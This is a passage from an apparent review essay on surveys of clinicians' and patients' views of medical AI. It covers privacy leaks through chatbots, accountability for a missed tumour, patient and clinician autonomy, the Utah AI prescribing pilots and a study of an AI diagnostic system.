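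Someone who treats privacy as an absolute limit would refuse to share data however much good it did. In the choice model from the first section, no number of extra cancers detected would persuade them to let the images leave the hospital. Most of the Welsh professionals don't take this view of reusing data for improvement. They may value a better tool more than the privacy lost, or they may think that sharing with proper safeguards costs patients no privacy worth protecting. Someone with the second view could still set a strict limit elsewhere. For example, a doctor can support reusing records without names and still believe that nobody should ever paste a named note into a public chatbot.

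The eight professionals who opposed AI ranked confidentiality eighth or ninth of the ten ethical principles, below solidarity. This makes it doubtful that their refusal was an absolute limit, though it looks more like one. A simpler explanation is that people who don't want AI in health care see no reason to help improve it. If so, their refusal reflects their view of AI more than their view of privacy, but eight people are too few to settle the matter.

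A doctor's willingness to share patients' data does not mean that the patients consent. Members of the public in the survey, who could answer as patients, were divided in the same way. Supporters and most undecided respondents favoured sharing, while opponents were against it. Agreement in principle may also depend on who receives the data, and some people who would share it with the NHS might refuse a company. Respondents trusted universities and the NHS more than the civil service or private organisations to develop health care AI, and commercial use of patient data was a common worry among UK doctors in Warrington and Holm's survey.

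The best argument for an absolute rule is that patients tell doctors embarrassing or dangerous things because they expect confidentiality. Each exception makes the next patient a little less likely to speak openly, and nobody can take back a disclosure. But doctors already share information with laboratories, specialists and public health authorities, and future patients have an interest in better tools. The argument for a strict rule is strongest for the named note, since the doctor could have removed the name or shortened the note. It is weaker for the reused records, where the risk to each patient is smaller and a better tool may depend on real data.

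### What people type into chatbots

Records of actual chatbot use are a better guide to practice than surveys. *Physician Use of Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) analysed 106,942 queries that 989 physicians, mostly in China, sent through one company's website between August 2023 and April 2024. Software searched the queries for the kinds of identifier listed in US privacy rules and found at least one in 2.68 percent of them. Names appeared in 958 queries, but these were not necessarily patients' names, since more than half of the 958 were writing and editing tasks, which could include a letter to a colleague. Medical numbers appeared in only 13 queries.

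This rate is low partly because about 60 percent of the physicians' chatbot queries concerned research and only 12 percent concerned clinical practice. The physicians had also agreed to the company's data collection in return for free access, which may have made them more careful. The search could also easily miss a patient who could be identified from a rare diagnosis and a few other details.

A small share of queries can also involve a large share of physicians. The 989 physicians sent an average of 108 queries each. If every query had the same 2.68 percent chance of containing an identifier, the chance that a physician with 108 queries sent at least one would be

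1 − (1 − 0.0268)^108 ≈ 0.95.

The true share is probably lower, because some physicians are likely to have sent many such queries and others none.

Surveys that count people instead of queries report higher figures. In *Health Professional Students' Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence During Clinical Placements*, 48 of 204 students who used generative AI (23.5 percent) reported entering a patient's name, address or similar identifier at least once. This includes 11 who thought they might have done so by accident, for example when copying text. Only three said they did it often. Almost half of the 204 had entered real medical data, with or without identifiers.

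There is less evidence on working staff. Becker's Hospital Review's *Shadow AI goes ‘mainstream’ in healthcare* reports a market research company's survey of 136 front-line staff. In the past month, 58 percent had used a general AI tool such as ChatGPT for work. Among those who used AI without approval, 17 percent said they sometimes or often included identifiable patient data, and another 27 percent said they rarely did but that it might slip through. If the unapproved users were roughly the same people as the 58 percent, the 17 percent would be about 13 people.

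The number of people using unapproved tools is uncertain. In another survey, by a company that sells medical AI, only 15 percent of doctors admitted to using an unauthorised tool, according to Fierce Healthcare's *57% of healthcare professionals have encountered or used unauthorized AI tools*. Some of the general tools in the first survey may have had a hospital's approval, and some doctors may not want to admit breaking a rule.

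In *Shadow AI in Swedish Health Care* (2026), Petersson and colleagues found a good deal of unapproved use among 357 Swedish physicians who already worked with AI. The physicians mainly used ChatGPT through personal accounts and on private devices, and some asked it for a second opinion on rare cases. The k-anonymity simulation showed that leaving out a patient's name protects them least when their case is rare.

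A recent European investigation based on more than 50 interviews with hospital staff, academics and patient advocates found that doctors under pressure were entering patient data into commercial chatbots without removing identifiers. 商傳媒's *歐盟法規重疊難遵從 歐洲醫師私用ChatGPT引發病患隱私隱憂* (2026), a Chinese-language news summary of the investigation, attributes the practice to heavy paperwork and overlapping EU rules that hospitals find hard to follow. The interviews can show that the practice exists and why, but not how common it is.

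A doctor who pastes a note into an AI tool may care about privacy but misjudge what threatens it. Figures like these therefore don't show that the 86 percent of US physicians who want privacy assurances are insincere. The figures also come from different people in different countries. In *Preparing tomorrow's physicians for AI-driven healthcare*, 84.1 percent of residents said that one should not share patients' names with general AI tools, but only 54.8 percent said so of clinical notes and 32.5 percent of medical images. A resident who leaves names out of her prompts but pastes in whole notes could sincerely believe that she is protecting her patients.

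Hospitals have often done little to correct such beliefs. In Stoiacovici and colleagues' Romanian survey, most regular users of chatbots used them for discharge summaries and referral or discharge letters, which concern particular patients. Yet only 26 of the 126 respondents knew of any guidance from their institution on using chatbots.

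## Accountability and liability

Hospitals that give staff no guidance on AI also leave it unclear who is answerable when AI contributes to a mistake. Surveys on this question use the terms "accountability", "responsibility" and "liability", often without distinguishing between them.

Moral responsibility means deserving blame or credit for what one did, even if nobody finds out. Accountability means having to answer to someone for a decision and its results, for example by explaining to a patient what went wrong. Two formal kinds of accountability are professional discipline, in which a licensing body can restrict or end a doctor's right to practise, and legal liability, in which a person or organisation has to compensate someone for harm.

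### A missed tumour

Suppose a hospital's AI system classifies a chest scan as clear. The radiologist notices a faint shadow near the heart, sees the AI result and reports the scan as normal. A year later, the patient learns that the shadow was a tumour and has spread. The developer had trained the system on very few tumours near the heart, and mentioned this only in an appendix to the instructions. The hospital had never tested the system on its own patients, and had increased the number of scans per shift when the system arrived.

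| | Radiologist | Hospital | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral responsibility | She dismissed a shadow she had seen | It raised the workload and skipped local testing | It knew of a weakness and barely warned users |
| Accountability to the patient | She can explain how she read the scan | It can explain why it bought the system and what it will change | It can explain why the system fails on such tumours, but seldom deals with patients |
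| Professional discipline | Possible if her reading fell far below professional standards | Does not apply to the hospital itself, though regulators may inspect it | Usually none, since engineers need no medical licence |
| Legal liability | Possible if she was negligent and this harmed the patient | Possible for her negligence or its own failings | Possible if a court finds the product defective or the warning inadequate |

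The details of liability vary between countries, but in any country one of the four rows can apply without the others. If the tumour was already incurable at the time of the scan, a court may find that the error caused no harm to compensate. The radiologist would be just as much to blame for dismissing the shadow, and she would still owe the patient an explanation. If the shadow was so faint that most careful colleagues would have missed it, she would hardly be to blame, but the patient could still expect her to explain the result. Wiliński and Ranisch, in *Meaningful Responsibilisation*, consider cases in which it would be unfair to hold medical staff responsible for what AI does.

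Many clinicians would hold the radiologist responsible for a tumour missed when using AI. One participant in *Perceptions of Health Care Professionals on the Integration and Use of AI*, an interview study in cancer care, said of a wrong interpretation that "it's always on the radiologist, not on the AI". Most participants in the UK interviews for *Evaluating accountability, transparency, and bias in AI-assisted healthcare decision-making* also thought that clinicians should ultimately bear responsibility, but many debated how far responsibility extends to developers and health care organisations. One doctor who signs treatment orders wondered how much of the blame for wrong AI advice should fall on the developers.

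*Ethical and practical challenges of generative AI in healthcare and proposed solutions*, a literature review, describes a proposed rule under which the developer is at fault only if the clinician used the software properly and carefully, and the clinician is at fault if the software merely assisted her. Under this rule, the radiologist would bear the blame because the AI only assisted her. But the rule leaves out the hospital, and it excuses the developer even though the developer buried a warning about a known weakness. AI experts interviewed for *Bridging perspectives* (2026) would probably assign the developer more blame. They said that professionals hold final responsibility, but some added that it may shift back to developers who do not train users clearly on what a system is for.

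Fear of a lawsuit could also affect how radiologists use AI. *From Assistance to Autonomy*, the plan for an experiment on AI in facial surgery, cites research in which mock jurors did not judge clinicians more harshly for following AI advice that matched the standard of care. However, doctors who disagree with AI may be more likely to lose a malpractice suit, according to research that Bettelheim (2026) describes in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*. The legal risk is probably greatest for a radiologist who dismisses an AI alarm that turns out to be correct. If she overrules an all-clear, the usual result is an unnecessary extra scan. Liability could therefore push radiologists to accept alarms they doubt, without making them more likely to question an all-clear like the one in the example.

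### Answering to the patient and avoiding blame

A respondent who wants "accountability" may want someone to answer to the patient after an error, or assurance that clinicians won't take the blame for an AI system's mistake.

Patients mostly have accountability in mind. In *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* (2026), one patient said of responsibility, "There has to be a physician behind it." The physicians agreed that responsibility stays with them, but pointed out that they do not control how the systems work. One would have liked developers to share responsibility but thought this unlikely. The review *Patient Concerns Regarding Artificial Intelligence Applications in Health Care* found that patients also want ways to object to an AI system's conclusions and have errors corrected, which compensation after the event does not provide.

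Pruski and colleagues grouped both meanings under one theme, accountability, in the Welsh survey's free-text answers. Members of the public wanted to know who would be responsible for harm, while professionals wanted to know how far they would be liable for an AI system's mistakes. Some respondents also worried that clinicians would blame AI for their own errors. Counting how often people mentioned accountability would therefore combine the wish to protect doctors with the fear that they will use AI to avoid blame.

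The AMA has also pursued both aims. It presents its 2026 framework for clinical AI liability as a call for "clear accountability to protect patients". The framework gives physicians, developers and health care organisations distinct responsibilities (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*). In November, the association called for federal and state laws to protect physicians from liability when AI products injure patients (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026, *Docs want legal shield from AI errors*).

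The two aims are compatible as long as liability moves to someone else who can pay, rather than disappearing. The radiologist could explain the error to the patient while the hospital or developer paid compensation. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the framework also targets indemnification clauses in vendors' contracts, which can require a customer to cover the vendor's losses if a patient sues. If a law protected the radiologist and a contract protected the developer, the hospital would bear the whole cost, even though it had no control over how the developer trained the system.

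Protection could also weaken moral responsibility. Most doctors interviewed for *Exploring doctors' perspectives on precision medicine and AI in colorectal cancer* (2025) thought that responsibility stays with doctors and their team, but one concern was that future doctors may feel less responsible for decisions they make with AI. That would be a loss for patients even if compensation became easier to get.

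### Dentists, lawyers and others in Romania

*Responsible Clinical AI in Dentistry* (Mihut, Pantea and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey that asked 287 volunteers the same questions about AI in dental care between April 2025 and April 2026. The respondents were 151 dental professionals, 72 legal professionals, 21 forensic physicians (who assess injuries and deaths for legal purposes) and 43 other stakeholders, mainly health care administrators and patient representatives. About two-thirds of the respondents lived in or around Bucharest.

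When asked who is responsible for an incorrect AI-assisted diagnosis, 77.4 percent of respondents named the clinician, 49.5 percent the AI developer and 28.3 percent the health care institution. Respondents could choose more than one answer, so the share who named only the clinician is unknown. If everyone named at least one of the three, that share could range from 22 percent, if nobody named both the developer and the institution, to 51 percent, if everyone who named the institution also named the developer.

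The groups disagreed most clearly about institutions. Among legal professionals, 45.7 percent named the institution, compared with 20.1 percent of dental professionals. The figure for forensic physicians was 9.5 percent, but that is only two people. Mihut and colleagues suggest that people in legal and organisational roles may give more weight to an institution's duties in choosing and supervising a system. Another possible reason is that many dentists work in small practices, where the dentist may be the institution.

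They also differed on whether professionals should need certification before using AI, with 78.9 percent of legal professionals and 52.3 percent of dental professionals in favor. Dentists would have to get certified themselves, so their lower support may reflect the burden as much as any view about accountability.

Mihut and colleagues found no statistically significant differences between groups on transparency, ethics and patient protection after correcting for the number of tests. Large majorities of the whole sample wanted testing on diverse populations (91.3 percent), legal audits of algorithms (90.8 percent) and a legal duty to tell patients when AI contributes to treatment decisions (84.3 percent). This suggests broad agreement, but the groups were too small to rule out moderate differences. People also agree more easily with safeguards when a question mentions no cost or delay.

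Uncertainty about liability appears to deter many people from using AI. In the survey, 74.0 percent said they would refrain from using AI if legal liability were unclear, and 74.5 percent wanted a dedicated legal framework for AI-related malpractice. But about a quarter of the sample were legal professionals, who would not be treating patients, so their answers about refraining from AI concerned what a dentist ought to do rather than what they would do themselves.

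The survey measured opinions about responsibility, which may differ from legal liability. For example, a dentist may think the developer is partly responsible, but the patient may be able to sue only the dentist. Only 32.8 percent of respondents were aware of the EU's AI Act.

### Anaesthetists and the effect of wording

*Anesthesiologists' Perspective on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Ultrasound-Guided Regional Anaesthesia* (Koçer Tulgar, Tulgar and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 285 anaesthesia specialists in Turkey, conducted in July and August 2022. In regional anaesthesia, which numbs part of the body, the doctor uses ultrasound to guide a needle close to a nerve. AI can label the structures on the screen to help the doctor reach the right spot. About 81 percent of the anaesthetists agreed that this would reduce complications.

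Nearly 67 percent nevertheless agreed that determining who is accountable when a complication occurs would be a problem. Only 9.5 percent thought AI would invade privacy by storing patients' ultrasound data, although an ultrasound image of a nerve is less sensitive than most medical data.

About half of respondents (51 percent) agreed that both the practitioner and the AI should be accountable. The survey item named the AI, not its developer. Because software cannot lose a licence or pay compensation, respondents may have taken "AI" to mean the developer. Some may have meant only that the AI had contributed to the error.

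Another statement placed responsibility solely on the practitioner. About 23 percent of the whole sample agreed, including 26.8 percent of those who routinely used ultrasound for regional anaesthesia and 11.1 percent of the others. This is far below the 77.4 percent who named the clinician in Romania. The word "solely" could account for most of the gap, because a Romanian respondent could name the clinician and still blame the developer. The difference between ultrasound users and others may be due to chance. Koçer Tulgar and colleagues compared answers to 20 statements by five characteristics, such as age and gender, and found only three significant differences, fewer than the five or so that chance alone would produce in 100 comparisons.

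Other questionnaires separate or merge the meanings of accountability in different ways.

| What the item asked | What a positive answer may mean |
|---|---|
| Who is responsible for a wrong AI-assisted diagnosis, with several answers allowed (Mihut and colleagues) | This party played a part, should explain or should pay |
| Whether the practitioner alone is responsible for a complication (Koçer Tulgar and colleagues) | Nobody else should share the blame |
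| How important it is that physicians are not liable for AI errors (the American Medical Association's surveys) | Clinicians should have protection |
| Whether accountability is unclear after an AI misdiagnosis (the survey of 600 Chinese physicians) | The rules are unclear, whatever they ought to be |
| Whether health care staff should keep final decision-making responsibility (*Is accuracy enough?*) | Staff should have the final say, or should answer for the result |

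The last item comes from a 2026 survey about AI in clinical neurophysiology, the testing of nerve and brain activity. Patients and health care staff both agreed with it strongly, and their answers were almost identical. But "responsibility" can mean control as well as accountability, so a doctor who wants to make the decision might give the same answer as a patient who wants to know whom to complain to.

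*Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (2025), a survey of university students, asked in separate items whether the doctor is responsible for errors from using AI and whether the programmers are, so students could hold both responsible. At least half agreed that the doctor is responsible.

Two further survey items would separate the wish for someone to answer to patients from the wish to be protected from liability: "After an error, a named person must explain to the patient what happened" and "A clinician who used an approved AI system with reasonable care should not have to pay for its errors." Someone could agree with both. If most doctors agreed only with the second, their support for accountability would be mainly a wish for protection.

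According to *From Assistance to Autonomy*, earlier surveys found that the public mostly holds physicians responsible for harm from AI-assisted care, while physicians more often point to developers and institutions. This difference needs careful interpretation. Physicians may be trying to avoid blame, but they may also know more about how much of an AI system's performance is outside their control. In *Current patient attitudes to artificial intelligence applications in radiology* (2026), 71 percent of respondents thought the doctor should be responsible for decisions involving AI, and 9 percent were opposed. *Trust in, acceptance of, and responsibility for, artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Spencer, Ihaddouchen and colleagues, 2026), a study from Rotterdam and Delft, considers responsibility from the perspectives of both patients and health care practitioners.

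### National guidance in Wales

The Welsh professionals ranked national guidance that covers legal liability first among five conditions for adopting AI, but the ranking does not show how much liability mattered to that choice. Some could have chosen the guidance because they wanted national instructions on testing and training rather than because they feared lawsuits. Supporters and opponents of AI ranked the conditions in much the same way, so the wish for guidance does not seem to depend on distrust of the technology.

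The high rank also depended on respondents seeing the option in a list. When Pruski and colleagues asked respondents to name the most important facilitators in their own words, themes such as legislation, governance and regulation were not prominent. Professionals may not think of guidance until someone suggests it, or they may see it as a practical step that matters only once a system has proved useful. Either way, the ranking is better evidence that they would welcome guidance than that liability is their main concern.

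The effect of guidance on each of the two meanings of accountability would also depend on its content. Guidance stating that radiologists answer for every report they sign would let patients know whom to hold accountable but give radiologists no protection. Radiologists would be protected if the guidance stated that the health service covers claims arising from approved systems. Either version would remove uncertainty, but the Welsh item did not measure which one the professionals wanted.

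### Explanations and tested reliability

In the Romanian survey, 87.8 percent of respondents said they would not trust an AI recommendation if they could not verify the reasoning behind it. This may be because clinicians must answer for their decisions, which means giving reasons for them. A radiologist who follows an AI system whose reasoning is hidden can explain why she followed it, but not why it produced that result. To answer fully to the patient, she needs an explanation from the system.

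The main reply is that tested reliability can take the place of an explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieves pain, and they could justify this by its effects. Similarly, a radiologist could tell a patient that the system had found 95 of every 100 tumours in a large trial, more than radiologists find without it. That is a good reason to rely on the system, even if nobody can say how it reached a particular result.

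However, an average can be misleading for an individual patient. Suppose ten of every 100 tumours lie near the heart, and the system misses three of those ten and two of the other 90. It finds 95 percent of tumours overall but only 70 percent of those near the heart. The radiologist in the example had seen a shadow near the heart, so she needed the second figure. Test results can replace an explanation only if they cover the kind of case the doctor is assessing. The Welsh professionals' top barrier was a concern of this kind, a lack of reassurance about performance in their own patient group.

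An explanation might not have helped her either. A system that reports a tumour can mark the suspicious area for the radiologist to check, but when it reports a clear scan it has nothing to mark. Explanations are therefore least useful for missed tumours, where a known failure rate is most useful. *From Assistance to Autonomy* notes that the quality of explanations can build or erode trust. A convincing explanation of a wrong result could also make a doctor less likely to check it.

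The Romanian figure does not show whether respondents would accept test results instead. "Verify" could mean following the system's reasoning step by step or checking its conclusion against the X-ray. Respondents were also judging AI in general, not a system they had used, and fewer than half were familiar with AI-based health care devices. Their median familiarity with standards for testing AI was only 2 on a scale from 1 to 10. People who know little about how researchers test a system may ask for explanations because they cannot judge test results.

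Respondents in the same survey seem to want both clear explanations and clinical testing before use, giving each a median rating of 10 out of 10. A factor analysis, which groups items that people tend to answer alike, put the importance of explanations with the importance of testing, separately from the questions about malpractice law and unclear liability. This suggests that respondents connect explanations more with whether a system works than with who is liable. But the question format may have produced this grouping, because every item in the first group used a ten-point scale, while most of those in the second were yes-or-no questions. In *Is accuracy enough?*, patients and staff named documented performance and representative training data as conditions for trust, along with clear responsibility and an understanding of how the system reaches its conclusions.

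There are other reasons to want explanations besides having to answer for a decision. Members of the public in Wales, who would not be liable for anything, ranked a professional's ability to explain an AI decision third of five facilitators. A patient may want to understand his diagnosis, and a doctor may want to learn from the system or catch its errors. (How much accuracy people would give up for an explanation is a question for a later section.)

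An experiment could test how much accountability contributes to radiologists' demand for explanations. Researchers could describe the same AI system to two randomly chosen groups of radiologists, telling one group that it would be liable for the system's errors and the other that the developer would be. If the first group were much more likely to insist on an explanation, liability would be part of the reason. If both groups insisted equally, changing liability law would probably do little to reduce the demand.

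## Human autonomy: patients, clinicians and the final decision

A survey respondent who wants people to stay in charge of medical AI may mean patient autonomy (patients make informed choices about their own care), clinician autonomy (clinicians are free to depart from a recommendation) or human control (a person has the final say).

Patient autonomy and clinician autonomy can conflict. Suppose an AI system recommends a cholesterol drug for a 78-year-old man, and he wants to take it. His doctor thinks the side effects would outweigh the benefit and refuses to prescribe it. A person has made the final decision and the doctor has used her judgement freely, but the patient does not get the treatment he wants. His right to informed consent lets him refuse treatment, but it does not usually oblige a doctor to provide treatment she thinks is wrong. He can still ask another doctor, but to make an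 informed choice he needs to know what the AI recommended and why his doctor disagrees.

A patient can also choose to do without human control, for example by getting a prescription from an app that involves no doctor. A radiologist who refuses to work with AI exercises her own autonomy, possibly at the expense of patients who wanted the software to check their scans.

Most survey items about autonomy measure only one or two of these meanings.

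| Item | Respondents | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians should be able to refuse to use AI in their practice | Welsh professionals | Clinician autonomy |
| Patients should be able to refuse the use of AI in their care | Welsh public | Patient autonomy |
| More professional input, or a faster and more automated process | Welsh professionals and public | Human control, and perhaps personal contact |
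| AI should make simple decisions about patients without a doctor | UK doctors | Human control |
| There must be a separate consent process for AI | UK doctors | Patient autonomy |
| Informed consent is important when AI contributes to a decision | Saudi physicians | Patient autonomy |
| Fear of losing control at work | German physicians | Clinician autonomy |

Health professionals can support one kind of autonomy more strongly than another. In Warrington and Holm's survey, for example, more UK doctors rejected decisions by AI alone than wanted a separate consent process.

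### Refusing AI and preferring professional input

Most of the Welsh professionals said that clinicians should be able to refuse to use AI, and most members of the public said that patients should be able to refuse it. Pruski and colleagues asked only the professionals about clinicians and only the public about patients, so the survey does not show whether professionals think patients should be able to refuse AI.

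Support for the right to refuse was stronger among people who opposed AI or were uncertain about it. The difference between opponents and supporters was statistically significant only among the public, where none of the 23 opponents rejected the right. Only eight professionals opposed AI, so the survey could have missed a real difference in that group.

A right to refuse AI is easy to grant while AI is optional. If it becomes part of standard care, a clinic may have no other way to treat patients who refuse it, and Pruski and colleagues note that asking for consent might then not be feasible. Clinicians who refuse to use AI could also harm patients if the software catches errors that clinicians would otherwise miss.

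Both Welsh groups preferred more professional input to a faster, more automated process, and all 31 opponents of AI chose more input. Some may have wanted a professional to make the decision, and others someone to talk to. The public's ranking of five conditions for adoption suggests that both matter. Their top condition was that the professional could go against the technology's recommendation, followed by an assurance that AI would not replace an appointment. Opponents of AI ranked the assurance about appointments slightly higher. Faster care was one of the two lowest-ranked conditions.

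In the free-text answers, however, some respondents worried that clinicians would reject AI recommendations without a good reason. A rule that clinicians must record why they overrule a system would address this worry and still leave the decision to them.

### Clinicians' views on AI prescribing

In *The Clinician's Veto*, LaRocco, Tan and colleagues (2026) asked 136 US clinicians authorized to prescribe drugs whether they would support AI agents that prescribe without a clinician's sign-off. The sample included 102 physicians, 30 nurse practitioners and four physician assistants. Most respondents worked in a single university hospital system.

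Few respondents supported letting AI prescribe or renew drugs. Support was highest for renewing low-risk drugs, at 23.5 percent for patients without complex medical needs and 14 percent for patients with them. For renewals of high-risk drugs and for all new prescriptions, it was 5 percent or less for both groups. The questionnaire did not define "low-risk", so respondents may have had different drugs in mind, such as a skin cream or a blood pressure tablet.

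The researchers also tested three hypotheses about what would make such prescribing safer:

- Most clinicians would not permit it unless the AI passed cases to a clinician when its confidence was low, and they would consider this safer if the confidence was calibrated.
- Clinicians would want to see different information depending on why the AI was unsure.
- Clinicians would hold organisations more responsible than individuals for harm, with a smaller gap if the AI had communicated its confidence.

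An AI system is calibrated if its confidence matches its record, so that about 90 percent of the prescriptions it is 90 percent sure of are right. In the survey, 67.4 percent of respondents said they would not permit AI to prescribe without a mechanism for passing on uncertain cases. Some of them may oppose AI prescribing even with such a mechanism, because a doctor who would never permit it had no other option that fitted her view better.

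Respondents rated a calibrated system as somewhat safer than one that never passes cases on (3.71 on a scale where 3 means "about the same") and an uncalibrated one as less safe (2.06). An uncalibrated system could create a false sense of security, since it may report high confidence when it is wrong. But the questionnaire did not explain "uncalibrated", so the word itself may also have lowered the rating.

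To test the hypothesis about information, the researchers described two cases that the AI had passed on to a clinician. In one, the AI was unsure because several drugs were defensible, and 71.0 percent of respondents wanted a summary of the competing options. In the other, it was unsure because it had seen few similar patients, and only 36.9 percent wanted the summary, while 46.9 percent wanted just the patient's clinical data. LaRocco and colleagues favour hiding the AI's recommendation in such cases because of automation bias, the tendency to defer to a computer even when it is wrong. This bias can undermine clinicians' autonomy even when they have the final say, because they may stop forming their own views.

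As predicted, the clinicians surveyed held organisations more responsible than individuals in all four hypothetical cases of a serious drug reaction. They gave patients the least responsibility, even though the patients had consented to the use of AI.

Support for AI prescribing was low, although 86 percent of respondents used AI at work. These findings are compatible because the uses listed in the survey ranged from dictation to decision support, and a clinician can check a drafted note before signing it. Respondents more familiar with AI did not clearly differ from the others on the main questions, but the groups were small.

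About half the respondents commented on what AI researchers were neglecting. Their main concern was that clinicians would take the blame for AI's mistakes. Others doubted that AI could match clinical judgement, because medical records are often incomplete and software may miss things such as body language. One pointed out that clinicians learn from renewal requests when a patient is due for a follow-up, so they could lose track if they no longer saw the requests. Some feared that drug or technology companies would influence the recommendations. A common suggestion was to limit AI to administrative work.

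LaRocco and colleagues acknowledge that people with negative views may have been more likely to respond. But at most one respondent in 20 favoured new prescriptions by AI, so this bias would have to be very large to hide majority support.

### AI prescribing in Utah

Utah is already testing a use of AI that few of these clinicians supported. A state office can temporarily waive rules for companies that want to try out AI, and it has done so for several prescribing pilots. In one, software from Doctronic renews existing prescriptions for 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as hypertension, diabetes and depression, according to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). The software can't issue new prescriptions, change treatment or handle controlled substances.

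In another pilot, an app from Nolla Health issues adults first prescriptions for acne creams and other topical treatments. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that the software can choose only from preapproved treatments and does not cover severe acne. The pilot ends in October 2027. Both pilots reduce human control in stages.

| Stage | Doctronic renewals | Nolla acne prescriptions | Human control of each decision |
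|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A physician approves every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy | A physician approves every prescription for 100 patients | Yes |
| 2 | Clinicians review soon after the AI issues renewals | The AI prescribes for 500 patients, and a physician reviews its decisions daily | No, but a physician can correct mistakes later |
| 3 | Clinicians review a random sample | A physician reviews a weekly sample | Only where a case goes to a physician |

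Reviewing a decision afterwards is weaker oversight than approving it beforehand. Later review may be enough for an acne cream, which a patient can stop using the next day, but if a drug causes a severe reaction with the first dose, the review comes too late to prevent it.

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot. The state refused because a physician was still reviewing every prescription renewal (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). That is a good answer for the first stage, but the board was mainly concerned about the later stages, which allow the AI to authorise renewals independently. The state also pointed out that patients and pharmacists can always ask for a human physician to review a case, which protects patient autonomy even in the last stage, when human control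 is weakest.

After about three months, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. It also had no robust evidence of benefit, since it planned to measure most outcomes in later stages. Physicians had approved every renewal up to then, so the safety record reflects the AI and physicians together.

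### The argument for a human final decision

The case for leaving the final decision to a person has three premises, and each could support the conclusion without the others.

1. People catch errors that AI would otherwise make.
2. Patients are owed a decision by a human being.
3. Someone must answer for the decision.

#### Catching errors

The premise about errors has become harder to defend as AI has improved. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system that coordinates several AI agents to work like a panel of doctors. The system requests information about a simulated case, orders tests and revises its diagnosis as results arrive. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), it correctly diagnosed 83 percent of 304 complex cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians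 correctly diagnosed 36 percent with textbooks and online references, and 22 percent without them. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80 percent and physicians 47 percent.

A person who diagnoses less accurately than AI could still improve its results by catching some of its mistakes, provided that she does not spoil too many of its correct answers. Let a be the share of cases the AI gets right, c the share of its wrong answers that a doctor corrects, and f the share of its right answers that she replaces with wrong ones. Together they are right in

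a(1 − f) + (1 − a)c

of cases. This is higher than a only if

c/f > a/(1 − a).

For an AI that is right 83 percent of the time, the right-hand side is about 4.9. A doctor who changes 5 percent of its right answers to wrong ones would therefore have to correct more than 24 percent of its wrong answers to improve on its accuracy. If the AI were right half the time, the share of wrong answers she corrected would only have to be larger than the share of right answers she changed. If it were right 95 percent of the time, the first share would have to be more than 19 times the second.

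The Microsoft study did not measure c or f, because the physicians worked without the AI. They diagnosed 36 of every 100 cases correctly, which could include all 17 that the AI missed, or none of them. Automation bias would lower c, since a doctor who defers to the system corrects few of its errors. There is also some evidence that doctors discard good advice. In Wu and colleagues' randomised study, physicians often left out good recommendations that AI had made.

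The Doctronic pilot shows what checking finds with real patients, though for a much simpler task. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results for the first five months. For every 1,000 requests, they work out roughly as follows:

| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| The AI recommended renewal | 720 |
| The first physician agreed | 655 |
| The first physician wanted more information, but a second found the renewal appropriate | 43 |
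| Neither physician found it appropriate | 22 |
| The AI passed the case to a physician | 280 |
| The physician considered this overly cautious | 87 |

Physicians questioned 65 of the 720 renewals, and about two-thirds of their queries look unnecessary in hindsight. The check could be worthwhile even if most queries are mistaken, because an unnecessary query may only delay a renewal, while a wrong renewal can injure someone. The remaining 22 cases are not proven errors. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians and the sample was small. The state has begun an independent review.

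#### What simulated cases leave out

Simulated cases have a known answer and findings that someone has already written down. A real patient may forget a symptom, hide how much he drinks or describe chest pain as indigestion, but a doctor can also notice that he is short of breath as he walks in. Physicians in a simulation can't make such observations, so the study may understate how well they do in practice. But they also avoid the interruptions and tiredness of a real shift, which could make them do better than they would in practice.

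The physicians in the study worked alone. Сизов (2026) points out in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* that specialists or teams, whom the study did not include, usually handle cases this complex. This matters less for the typical emergency cases, where the AI was still 33 points ahead. The same article reports that much of the improvement came from stronger underlying AI models, so newer models may widen the gap.

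The simulations also did not test whether patients received better treatment or lived longer. A diagnosis is usually right or wrong, but the best treatment often depends on what the patient wants. An elderly man with slow-growing prostate cancer may prefer regular check-ups to surgery that could leave him incontinent. An AI that recommends surgery has not necessarily made a medical error, and clinicians would still need to ask him what he prefers even if the system were more accurate.

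Microsoft plans a study at a Boston hospital in which patients will talk to the system and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent ones. To find out whether giving physicians the final decision improves accuracy, researchers would also need to let some physicians see and change the AI's diagnosis, then count how many errors they corrected and introduced.

For now, the evidence suggests that a human check is most likely to help where the AI is often wrong, the doctor has information that the software lacks, and a mistake is hard to reverse. The prescribers' answers partly follow this pattern, with more support for AI on low-risk renewals than on high-risk ones.

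#### What patients are owed

The claim that patients are owed a human decision does not depend on accuracy. A clinician can listen to a patient's reasons, understand what losing a leg would mean to him and change her mind. A patient whose operation is refused by software alone may feel that nobody considered his case, even if the refusal was medically correct. The Welsh public's wish to keep appointments with a professional fits this concern, though people may also expect better care from one.

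But people can waive what others owe them. If a woman uses the Nolla app because she wants an acne cream tonight, and she knows how the app works, the absence of a doctor does not wrong her. Requiring a doctor's approval against her wishes would protect human control but reduce her autonomy.

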